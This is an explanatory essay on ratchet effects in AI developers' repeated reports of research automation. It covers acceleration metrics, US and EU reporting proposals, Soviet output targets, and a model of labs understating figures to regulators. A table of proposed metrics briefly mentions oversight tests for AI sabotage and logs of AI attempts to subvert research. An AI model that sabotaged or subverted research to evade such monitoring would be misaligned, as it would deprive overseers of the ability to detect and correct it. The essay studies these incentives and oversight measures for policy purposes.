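# Ratchet effects in repeated reporting of AI research automation

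## What AI developers report about automated research and what a ratchet effect is

A ratchet effect is the loss of effort or honesty that follows when current results raise future requirements. Suppose an AI developer truthfully tells its regulator that its models improved twice as fast this year as they did before AI helped build them. The regulator worries and adds obligations for next year, including outside tests before each release, tighter security, and an audit of how staff use AI internally. A year later, the company is moving at three times the old pace. Because its last honest report led to new obligations, its managers might now use a defensible method to report 2.2 times instead. The regulator would then write rules based on an underestimate of the company's pace.

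The example is hypothetical, since no known rule uses a fixed formula to set obligations based on a reported speedup. "Ratchet effect" also refers to a separate idea in public finance, that government spending rises in a crisis and never falls all the way back.

In the economics of regulation, the ratchet effect usually concerns costs. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* gives the standard result that a firm hesitates to reveal how efficient it is, because showing low costs invites stricter constraints later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), explaining the work that won Jean Tirole that year's economics prize, wrote that a producer that foresees these constraints also works less hard. For an AI developer, the equivalent of low costs is fast progress. But "fast progress" can mean several things, and developers' published numbers differ a lot depending on which one they measure.

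### Code, researchers and the pace of progress

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several kinds of figures. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This figure measures output on one task, and they added that it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Elsewhere, the same page uses 2021–2025 as the comparison period instead of 2024. The choice of period matters because code per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and started to climb in 2025.

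Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. That figure is an automation level, the share of the work done by AI, and does not by itself measure how much faster the work goes. It also depends on which code is counted, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

A researcher's overall productivity covers everything they get done, including reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

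The most important quantity for public safety is the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster a developer's AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. In April 2026, Anthropic put AI's contribution to this factor "well short of" a doubling. The company therefore gave figures of eight, four and less than two for the same spring, which could all be right.

### How eightfold code becomes less than a doubling

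Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked through the conversion in a note of July 2026. Suppose that before AI a researcher spent half the working day on code and half on everything else. AI then multiplies the code by eight and leaves the rest alone. A Cobb–Douglas production function, the usual first choice in economics for combining two inputs, gives research output as

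$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

where $q_n$ is the amount of code, $q_o$ the amount of other work and $\beta$ the share of time that went to coding before AI. With $\beta = 0.5$, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.83. Kwa calls this factor researcher uplift: AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times faster at everything.

Code and other work may not combine so neatly, so Kwa also tried a more general function in which code can be a good or a poor substitute for the rest. The answer hardly changed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time elsewhere, spending only about 17% of it on coding in one case, and AI must make each coding hour some 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a per-hour speedup of about five is enough. Both cases give an answer between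 2.7 and 3. The guess about $\beta$ matters far more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, but the same formula gives 1.9 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The estimate also depends on how much the extra code is worth. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same work. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though the sample was tiny. If the same held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

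Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thought that Kwa relied too heavily on a single metric. Rush estimated that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen only about 2.5-fold. The Cobb–Douglas formula converts that to an uplift of 1.6. A reader of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong made a related complaint from experience, saying that easier coding had let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

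Research speeds up by less than researcher uplift, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not create more of it. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Rush's more sceptical numbers would make it about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of about 3.5.

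Compute rarely stays fixed, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used the same formula to argue that a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In this analysis, AI explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. A developer could therefore report its overall pace correctly but be wrong about how much of it is due to AI.

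Faster research speeds up capability progress by a smaller factor, because models also improve when developers train them with more compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall capabilities to improve twice as fast. Applying that ratio to the figure of 1.77 gives an overall speedup of only 1.4 or 1.5. Working backwards, Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of capability progress would take a researcher uplift of roughly four to nine at the start, and maybe ten by now, since the easy discoveries go first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelve.

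The November figure of 10 is four times the July figure of 2.5. Newer models account for some of the gap, and Kwa counted only AI's help with code. Much of the rest is probably because the conversions are so imprecise that a developer could defend a wide range of numbers in good faith.

### Fourteen metrics and who would see them

Better measurement would narrow that choice. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for companies, governments and outside research groups to track. They rated how sensitive each metric would be to share and suggested who should handle most of them. They did not sort the metrics by how far an auditor could check them, so the last column below is an inference from how a company would collect each one.

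| Metric | Who would track or receive it | Sensitivity | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Companies | Low | Rerun the tests |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies | Low to moderate | Repeat the trial, at some cost |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Nobody named | Low to moderate | Rerun inside the company |
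| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Nobody named | Low to moderate | Rerun the tests |
| 5. Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Nobody named | Low to moderate | Training records, new runs |
| 6. Staff estimates of their own speedup | Companies; outside groups design the survey | Low | Very little (self-estimate) |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, governments; outside groups design the survey | High | Very little (self-estimate) |
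| 8. How researchers spend their time | Companies; outside groups build the software | Low to moderate | Software logs |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work | Companies | Moderate to high | Samples of the work |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, governments | Moderate to high | Incident logs |
| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Companies, outside groups | Moderate to high | Staff records |
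| 12. Compute by type of use | Companies, governments, outside groups | High | Computing records |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Companies, governments | Moderate | Accounts |
| 14. What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high | Written policy against practice |

Chan and colleagues had in mind confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. The staff survey is cheap to run and fairly harmless to publish, but it is among the weakest evidence on the list because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR study, open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about the same amount.

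Hard records can also be difficult to interpret. An auditor can verify compute's exact share of research spending, but that share might have risen because of a bigger training run or more expensive chips rather than automation. Headcount can hold steady, or even grow, as long as some human task remains the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab could automate most of its research and see little acceleration while one such task remains. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

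The fourteen metrics also do not remove the incentives of the people who report them. Chan and colleagues expected companies to publish strong test results for marketing and recruitment, and to leave weak ones unpublished. This gives companies a reason to overstate automation. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released its June figures, as Fortune (2026) noted, and an eightfold gain presumably appeals to investors. But Chan and colleagues also wrote that companies might understate automation, which here means reporting a value below their own best estimate, for fear of government intervention. Which motive is stronger depends on what happens after a company submits its report.

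### What it takes for a ratchet to form

Economists would describe the regulator as a principal and the lab as its agent. A principal wants something from the relationship and sets its terms, and an agent acts under those terms but knows things the principal doesn't. In the model of Laffont and Tirole (1988), a firm carries out a project in each period, and the cost depends on both the firm's built-in efficiency and how hard it works in that period. The regulator sees the cost but has to guess how much of it reflects efficiency and how much reflects effort. An AI regulator who reads an acceleration factor has a similar problem, because a low number could come from a slow lab or from a fast lab that measured itself cautiously.

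A ratchet needs four conditions, and it disappears if any one of them fails.

1. The lab reports repeatedly. A lab that reports once and never again has no later obligation to protect. Developers already publish acceleration figures in series, if not yet on a regulator's timetable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traced Anthropic's from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to about 1.7 in another's, with METR's estimate of about 1.9 following in November.

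2. The lab has private information that lasts. If the regulator could see the true acceleration for itself, shading the report would achieve nothing. And if this year's speed were pure luck, the report would be no guide to next year and would give no grounds for changing the rules. Economists call a lasting hidden fact of this sort the firm's type. Outsiders do struggle to see it: METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out with most of its key evidence redacted, and its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

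3. The regulator revises obligations in light of the reports. It need not use a formula. A lab that merely expects an alarming number to bring tougher treatment has the same reason to hold back. If the regulator files the reports away and never acts on them, or if the obligations were going to tighten on a fixed date anyway, a high figure costs the lab nothing.

4. No binding promise rules the revision out. The Royal Swedish Academy's account, in its *Popular information* on the prize, starts from a regulator and a producer who can sign only a series of short contracts. A low-cost producer does well under the first contract, and the regulator then has every reason to toughen the next. A promise not to do so would help only if the regulator could not cheaply break it after reading the report.

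The last condition is harder to remove for AI than for an electricity company. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator tightens terms to stop a firm from keeping too much profit, and could let the firm keep some of that money in exchange for honest figures. But if a regulator learns that an AI lab's progress has tripled, that may be a real danger, and keeping a promise not to tighten the lab's obligations would then leave the public less protected.

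## Rules and proposals that let a report raise later obligations

As of December 2026, rules that tie developers' later obligations to what they report about automated research are mostly proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, set out a detailed version in its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Several bills in Congress would allow something similar, but the laws in force go much less far. These proposals and laws differ in whether developers report repeatedly, whether a report can change their later obligations, whether a formula or an official's judgement decides the change, and whether obligations can fall again.

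### The laws in force

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and how it will respond to them. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, as the American Enterprise Institute noted in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

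*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares the state laws with Europe's approach. Companies sign the European Union's Code of Practice voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Like the state laws, the code requires developers to keep a safety framework and update it regularly, publish at least part of it, assess and reduce the dangers of their models, and report serious incidents. The reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and depends on the incident's severity in California and the EU.

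Developers already report more than once. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send a state office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. But these reports cover danger, and they include the speed of research only if a company decides it is relevant. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that SB 53 and RAISE cover models a company uses only internally but require no disclosures specific to automated research.

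The state laws also leave each developer to write its own framework, so any new duty triggered by a test result is usually one the developer chose for itself. ARI complains that developers can revise these commitments at will. A developer that can do so has little reason to distort its reports to the state, because it can change the commitment instead.

In January 2024 the federal government used emergency production powers to collect information privately from developers, and that September it proposed a rule that would have made regular reporting a permanent requirement. Fist and colleagues point out that it never finalised the rule.

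Officials can also react to a disclosure without such a rule. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to consider government review of powerful models before release, for the first time under the Trump administration. The order that followed in June was voluntary, and the concern was hacking rather than research speed. Still, within about two months, news of one model's capabilities had changed what the government asked of developers. By August, ARI wrote that the administration regularly prevented releases on unspecified criteria. A lab in that situation cannot know which reported number would prompt the government to act, but it might reasonably expect that an alarming one would.

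### ARI's filings and the next round of standards

ARI's blueprint would replace this with a written procedure for a handful of companies. It covers developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would check compliance. The companies would also file confidential reports on the automation of their own research.

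ARI borrowed the timetable from US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and give prompt notice of major events. Developers would file every quarter. If automation shifted materially between filings, they would have four business days from discovering the shift to report it. The report would include measurements of the gain and note any safeguards the shift had triggered under the developer's own framework.

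The main figures would be those an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each of four categories. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI's work is worth, would only supplement them. This should make understatement harder, since a computing record leaves less room for judgement than a staff survey. But the share of compute measures only the automation level, so it doesn't show the acceleration factor.

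Each filing would also describe human review, including the share of the AI's autonomous outputs that a person examined. An increase in the AI's speed could show up in this share even if nobody reported the speed itself. Suppose that a lab's AI finishes 1,000 pieces of work a week and its staff check 200 of them, or 20%. If the AI's output triples and the staff still check 200, the share drops to about 7%. A regulator who saw this might make 20% the minimum in the next standards, and the lab would then need to check 600 pieces a week. These numbers are invented, and ARI proposes no such minimum, but its blueprint describes this route from filing to obligation.

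ARI says that findings from the filings can lead to tighter reporting obligations for a developer, help determine whether it is complying with its own framework, and inform the next cycle of standards. The regulator can also order a closer examination if a filing seems to warrant one. ARI sets no formula for any of this and leaves the standards to the regulator's independent judgement.

Extra reporting would fall only on the lab whose filing caused concern, but a higher standard would apply to its competitors too. A lab that reported a jump in automation would therefore not fall behind its rivals because of the standard, so honest reporting might hurt it less than if the new obligation applied to it alone. But with only a handful of companies filing, each report would make up a large part of what the regulator knows, so every lab would still have some reason to keep its own figures unremarkable.

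ARI's plan would also limit how far standards could come down. Advances in safety might allow the regulator to relax a technical requirement, but the public must never face lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. For example, the regulator could presumably reduce human review if monitoring software became as good at catching errors as human reviewers. It is less clear what would happen if the original worry turned out to be exaggerated. ARI does not define a safety margin, so a lab could not be sure that a requirement based on one unusual quarter would ever be removed. The regulator could add new areas of risk but could not simply drop any of the five that ARI would write into the statute, which include automated AI research.

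A second ratchet in the blueprint concerns safety measures. ARI wants the minimum requirements to be informed, but not limited, by what developers have shown to be feasible, so a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt the regulator to require more in later cycles. For example, if one lab shows it can have people check half of the code its AI writes without slowing down much, the regulator might then require every lab to do the same.

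This could discourage labs from trying, or at least from disclosing success. It could also encourage them, because a lab that can meet a requirement at low cost gains when its rivals must spend more to meet it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the lab expects the regulator to require only what the lab has shown it can do or to go further. Something similar already happens without a formal rule. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed.

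ARI put some limits on the scheme. A truthful disclosure alone brings no penalty, and the whole regime ends after nine years unless Congress renews it.

### The bills in Congress

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, large developers would give the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. A new Under Secretary would both review these reports and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, revisiting the requirements at least once a year and updating them as necessary or appropriate. The provisions on the reports and on the yearly reviews do not refer to each other.

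The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which would report at least every six months, and more often if the risks seemed to call for it. If new capabilities invalidated its last favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplement with any further corrective actions, and the developer would have another seven days to say how it would respond to them. This is much faster than a yearly review, but it relies on what the verifier learns from the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, so the developer would gain less by slanting its own summary.

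Obligations under the July text could fall as well as rise. Its yearly review has no equivalent of ARI's protected margins. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. The Under Secretary could reduce regulation by raising the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending at which the law applies, but would have no power to lower them.

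Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it less prescriptive than two newer proposals and wrote that it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to regulating the acceleration factor itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which might effectively ban fully automated AI research.

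Under such a bound, a lab that reported tripling its pace might be admitting that it had already broken a limit. That is a stronger reason to understate the pace than the prospect of more paperwork next year. But the draft would also put government evaluators inside the companies, and they would be hard to mislead for long. Jacobs described the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes" when her office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) in November. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

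Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing could produce a ratchet even if the law had no clause about revising its requirements. Developers would have to apply again for each new model, and unless the law prevented it, the regulator could ask for more based on what the previous application revealed.

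Representative George Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), also a House bill, is much narrower but deals directly with automated research. CAISI's parent agency tests some models before release under written agreements with their developers. The bill would forbid new agreements unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to build the model. The disclosure could include any metric the company keeps in the ordinary course of business, an estimate of how much the AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate. The agency would also use the answers to track trends.

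Whitesides's bill does not raise a developer's obligations in response to its answers. Participation in the testing would stay voluntary, MeriTalk reported, citing the office of the bill's co-lead, Representative Pat Harrigan. A lab worried that its figures might lead to new obligations could decline to take part. It could also stop tracking an awkward metric, although the agency might still ask it for an estimate.

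| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Are reports repeated? | How could a report change later obligations? | Can obligations fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | Proposal | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Regulator's judgement: more reporting, tighter standards | Technical rules can; safety margins cannot |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Quarterly summaries; outside assessments at least every six months | Judgement: yearly rule review, corrective actions, emergency orders | Yes |
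| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Tests before internal or public deployment | Judgement: CAISI may require limits on growth | Presumably, if CAISI loosens a limit |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before each release | Judgement, through the next licence | Presumably, at the next licence |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | On request, during voluntary testing | No mechanism in the bill | No added obligations to reduce |
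| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State laws | Framework updates and incident reports | Mainly through the developer's own framework | Yes, if the developer revises its framework |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary to sign | Framework updates and incident reports | Through framework updates; no known formula | Possible when a framework changes |

### Thresholds, floors and discretion

Under these rules and proposals, a report can raise later obligations in three ways, each of which would give a lab a different reason to care about the number it reports. The first is a threshold, where an obligation starts when a measurement crosses a stated line. Safety frameworks under the state laws already use thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic has set itself a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Fist and colleagues recommend thresholds for automated research too. If a company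 crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. They argue that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress might still agree in advance on what to do if it reached a certain point.

A lab far from the threshold has little to gain from understating its acceleration factor. If the threshold were 2, a lab with a true factor of 1.4 would face no new duties whether it reported 1.4 or 1.3. But a lab at 2.1 could avoid all the new duties with a small and perhaps defensible change of method.

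A floor that cannot fall makes a single high report expensive for much longer. Suppose a report at the end of a regime's first year leads to new duties costing $10 million a year, and the lab's pace then drops back to normal. If the duties lapse after a year, the report costs the lab $10 million. If they last until the end of the regime's ninth and final year, it costs $80 million. ARI's protected margins would work less mechanically, but they would also tend to prolong the cost of a high report. They would also stop companies from weakening their safeguards once attention has moved elsewhere, as ARI intends.

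Discretionary tightening, the most common form in the federal proposals, lets an official decide how to respond to a report. The official can ignore a jump that comes from a new way of counting, or act on a danger that no threshold covers. But because neither the trigger nor the added burden is fixed in advance, the lab has to guess how the official will react before it decides what to report, so it might understate even a modest increase.

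## Soviet output targets and the arithmetic of planning from past results

Soviet factory managers had less guessing to do, because they knew that planners usually set a factory's next target by adding a bit to its latest output. Economists call this planning from the achieved level. Suppose a factory had a target of 1,000 tractors and made 1,020. Its next target might be 1,050. If it had made 1,200, the planners would have started from 1,200, and the manager would have had to increase output beyond that.

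Planners based targets on past output because they didn't know how much each factory could produce. Each factory's manager knew much more but had good reasons not to tell them. Planners at least knew that a factory could make as much as it had made the year before.

A planned economy could not easily drop targets and pay managers a fixed amount for each unit, as the economist Martin Weitzman explained in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Planners have to coordinate factories that supply each other, so they need to know in advance roughly what each one will make. If a steelworks delivers too little, the tractor factory it supplies stops, and if it delivers far too much, the extra steel is nearly worthless.

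### How managers protected themselves

Joseph Berliner, an American economist, studied Soviet managers largely by interviewing emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. He described his findings in a 1952 article, *The Informal Organization of the Soviet Firm*, and a 1957 book, *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. Managers depended on bonuses for meeting the plan, and a factory that fell short could lose the whole bonus. Berliner found that managers therefore built up what he called a safety factor by understating to planners how much the factory could make and asking for more materials than they needed.

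A manager whose factory could make 1,200 tractors might argue for a target of 1,000 and then make 1,020, which would earn the bonus while revealing little of the factory's spare capacity. In lecture notes that draw on Berliner's article, Grigoriadis describes the targets as "always up, never down" and writes that managers had an incentive to fulfil them only modestly.

Berliner's informants were emigrants describing factories from memory, so their accounts are better evidence that managers hid capacity than of how much output the country lost. Managers would also have kept some spare capacity without a ratchet, because supplies often arrived late and spare capacity let them catch up.

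The most famous Soviet production record shows how one worker's result could raise other workers' quotas. In August 1935 the miner Alexei Stakhanov cut 102 tonnes of coal in one shift, about 14 times his quota, while helpers propped up the roof behind him. The government celebrated him and encouraged other workers to set records. In 1936 it raised quotas in mining and many other industries, including for workers who had never tried to break a record.

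Managers could hide capacity at two points in the year. Before planners set a target, managers could understate how much their factory could make. Weitzman thought this was probably the bigger problem, because it turned planners and managers into adversaries and planners had to hire experts to check managers' claims. After planners set the target, managers could hold back output so that the next target would be lower. According to Weitzman, this second problem persisted in a milder form even after a 1971 reform let managers choose their own targets.

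Planners couldn't solve the problem by setting very high targets either. Weitzman warned that the ratchet might then tempt managers to miss the target by a wide margin. A manager who has already lost the bonus earns nothing this year by making a few more tractors, and the extra output could still raise next year's target. The shortage would spread to every factory waiting for those tractors.

### What one extra tractor is worth

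*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who weighs a bigger reward now against harder targets later. An explicit rule sets future targets from past performance, and luck also affects output. A simple version without luck shows how strong the effect can be.

Suppose the manager earns a bonus of $b$ for each unit above the target and loses $b$ for each unit below it. Each year the planner raises the target by a share λ of that year's excess. This share is the revision weight. If $y_t$ is output in year $t$ and $q_t$ is the target, then

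$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda\,(y_t - q_t)$$

The planner might also add a fixed increase every year, but that would happen whatever the manager did, so it doesn't affect the calculation.

Now suppose the manager makes one extra tractor this year and leaves all later output unchanged.

1. The extra tractor earns $b$ this year.
2. Next year's target is λ higher than it would have been, so the manager loses λ$b$ of next year's bonus.
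3. Because next year's excess is smaller by λ, the planner's next revision is smaller by λ². The target in the second year is therefore higher by λ − λ², or λ(1−λ).
4. By the same reasoning, the target is λ(1−λ)² higher in the third year, λ(1−λ)³ higher in the fourth, and so on.

Money that arrives later is worth less to the manager. If the discount rate is $r$, a rouble next year is worth 1/(1+$r$) roubles today. The value today of all the lost bonuses is

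$$b\left[\frac{\lambda}{1+r} + \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \cdots\right] = \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda}$$

The sum is simple because each term is the previous one multiplied by (1−λ)/(1+$r$). Subtracting it from the original bonus gives what the extra tractor is really worth to the manager:

$$b - \frac{b\lambda}{r+\lambda} = b\,\frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

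With $r$ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this is one sixth of $b$. The table shows the same calculation for a bonus of 100 roubles.

| Year | Increase in target (tractors) | Change in bonus (roubles) | Value today (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0 | +100 | +100.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −50 | −45.45 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −25 | −20.66 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −12.50 | −9.39 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −6.25 | −4.27 |
| All later years | Halves each year | −6.25 | −3.56 |
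| Total | | 0 | +16.67 |

Before discounting, the later losses add up to exactly 100 roubles. The bonus therefore works like an interest-free loan. The manager repays all of it over the following years and gains only from having the money early.

How much output the country loses depends on how hard the extra tractors are to make. Suppose the first tractor beyond a comfortable pace is one rouble's worth of trouble for the manager, the second is two, and so on. A bonus of 100 roubles per extra tractor would then make it worthwhile to build 100 of them without a ratchet, but only 16 with it.

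### Patience, floors and promises

A larger revision weight λ weakens the incentive. At a discount rate of 10%, the manager keeps half the bonus if λ is 0.1, but only one eleventh if λ is 1, meaning the planner adds the whole excess to the next target.

Patience also weakens the incentive. If λ is 0.5 and the manager discounts the future by only 2% a year, the extra tractor is worth one twenty-sixth of the bonus. If the manager doesn't discount at all, it is worth nothing, however small λ is, because a smaller λ only spreads the lost bonuses over more years. A manager who expects to move to another factory soon has less reason to worry about higher targets, since a successor will have to meet them.

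The formula assumes that a year below target lowers the next target. If targets could only rise, the manager might do much worse. If a manager who would otherwise meet the target exactly every year produced one extra tractor, the target would permanently rise by half a tractor, and the manager would lose 50 roubles a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 500 roubles today, five times the bonus for the extra tractor. A rule that safety margins must never fall, like the one ARI proposes, could have a similar effect on an AI lab.

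In Weitzman's model, the manager knows the revision rule from the start, and the planner always keeps to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, pointed out that the model assumes this commitment, while real planners usually did not commit to any rule for revising targets. They thought this was crucial for understanding the ratchet effects that people had actually observed. But the arithmetic shows that even when the planner commits to a published formula, the manager has a reason to hold back if the formula uses the latest result to set the next target. Similarly, an AI regulator that announced exactly how it would turn reports into obligations would save labs some guesswork but still give them a reason to understate their automation.

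A planner who insisted on such a formula could restore the incentive by paying more. In the example, a bonus of 600 roubles per tractor would be worth 100 roubles to the manager after all the later losses. But to set the right bonus, the planner would need to know how patient the manager is.

Managers also don't always hide capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, studied a manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for beating it. They found that the manager produces below capacity only under certain conditions, and that planners can use a ratchet to make managers reveal how fast average capacity is growing.

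The tractor example suggests one way that a planner can see growth accurately even when managers hold back. Suppose new machines raise the factory's comfortable pace by 30 tractors a year. If the manager always stops at 16 tractors above that pace, output also grows by 30 a year. The planner sees the correct growth but never learns that the factory could have made 84 more tractors each year. An AI lab that understated its acceleration factor by the same amount in every report would likewise show the correct trend, even though every reported figure was too low.

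### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

AI labs face the same basic trade-off between this year's result and later burdens. But a Soviet manager who wanted a lower target next year usually had to produce less this year, which meant fewer tractors for the country and a smaller bonus for the manager. A lab can keep its research going at full speed and change only the number it sends to the regulator. Society then loses accurate information but no AI progress. The lab also sacrifices less than the manager did, since its main risk is getting caught.

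Better auditing would make the lab's position more like the Soviet manager's. If the regulator checks computing records instead of relying on staff estimates, a lab that wants a lower figure may have to change what it does. It might delay giving a task to AI, for example, or run the work so that it falls into a less worrying category. Real slowing or wasteful reorganisation might then replace some of the understatement, as it did in Soviet factories.

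A Soviet manager's bonus came from the same system that set the targets, whereas a lab gets its money from customers and investors, who may pay more for faster progress whatever the regulator does. A lab is therefore less likely to slow its research just to keep its obligations light. For the same reason, it might want to show investors a high figure and the regulator a low one, which is harder if both can see the same report.

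Soviet planners could count roughly how many tractors a factory produced, even though they couldn't see its capacity. An acceleration factor, however, is itself an estimate, so a lab can understate it even when the regulator can see its code, models and staff records.

Planning from last year's result also works best when capacity changes slowly. AI research is speeding up quickly, so even honest reports would soon be out of date. Suppose a lab accurately reports an acceleration factor that rises by one every year, and each year the regulator moves its assumed figure halfway to the latest report. The regulator's rules would end up based on a figure two below the true one.

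Fast growth could strengthen the lab's incentive to understate, because obligations might cost more as its business grows. In the tractor example, suppose the value of each tractor above or below target doubled to 200 roubles next year. Raising that year's target by half a tractor would then cost the manager 100 roubles, worth about 91 today. That loss would cancel nearly the whole bonus from the extra tractor within a year. However, a lab that expects Congress to replace the rules soon has less reason to worry about how this year's report will affect them.

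## How a lab would understate, smooth or delay its yearly report

If an AI lab gives a higher acceleration factor in its yearly report, it may impress investors now but face heavier obligations later. A small model, whose rule and numbers are both hypothetical, illustrates how a lab might weigh these effects.

### A model of one lab's report

The lab's true acceleration factor is θ, and it reports $m$. The regulator takes the report at face value and mixes it with this year's obligation $q_t$ to set next year's:

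$$q_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,q_t + \lambda\,m_t$$

If this year's obligation is 1, the lab reports 2, and λ is 0.5, then next year's obligation is 1.5. Each unit of obligation costs the lab $c$ a year in tests, audits and security. Each unit of reported acceleration earns it $v$ at once, from investors or recruits who like fast progress. The penalty for misreporting is $\frac{k}{2}(\theta-m)^2$. It represents the risk of getting caught, the work of defending an odd method, and the difficulty of finding staff willing to sign the report.

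The cost of misreporting grows with the square of the gap between truth and report, so a small gap costs almost nothing. If $k$ is 2, a gap of 0.1 costs 0.01 and a gap of 1 costs 1. Other economic models treat misreporting the same way. *Truth and Deception* (2026) uses a squared cost in a model of someone who knows more than their audience, and names a firm filing with a regulator as one possible application. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) squares the distance from the truth in a model where two biased sources try to sway one decision-maker. Squaring the gap mainly keeps the mathematics simple, and a real lab's costs could grow differently as the gap widens.

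Suppose the lab considers raising its report a little. For each unit of increase:

1. It earns $v$ now.
2. Its misreporting cost falls by $k(\theta-m)$, because the report moves closer to the truth.
3. Its later obligations rise just as the targets did in the tractor example, which costs it $c\lambda/(r+\lambda)$ in today's money at a discount rate of $r$.

The lab does best where the gains from a slightly higher report just equal the cost, so that $v + k(\theta-m) = c\lambda/(r+\lambda)$. Rearranging gives the understatement:

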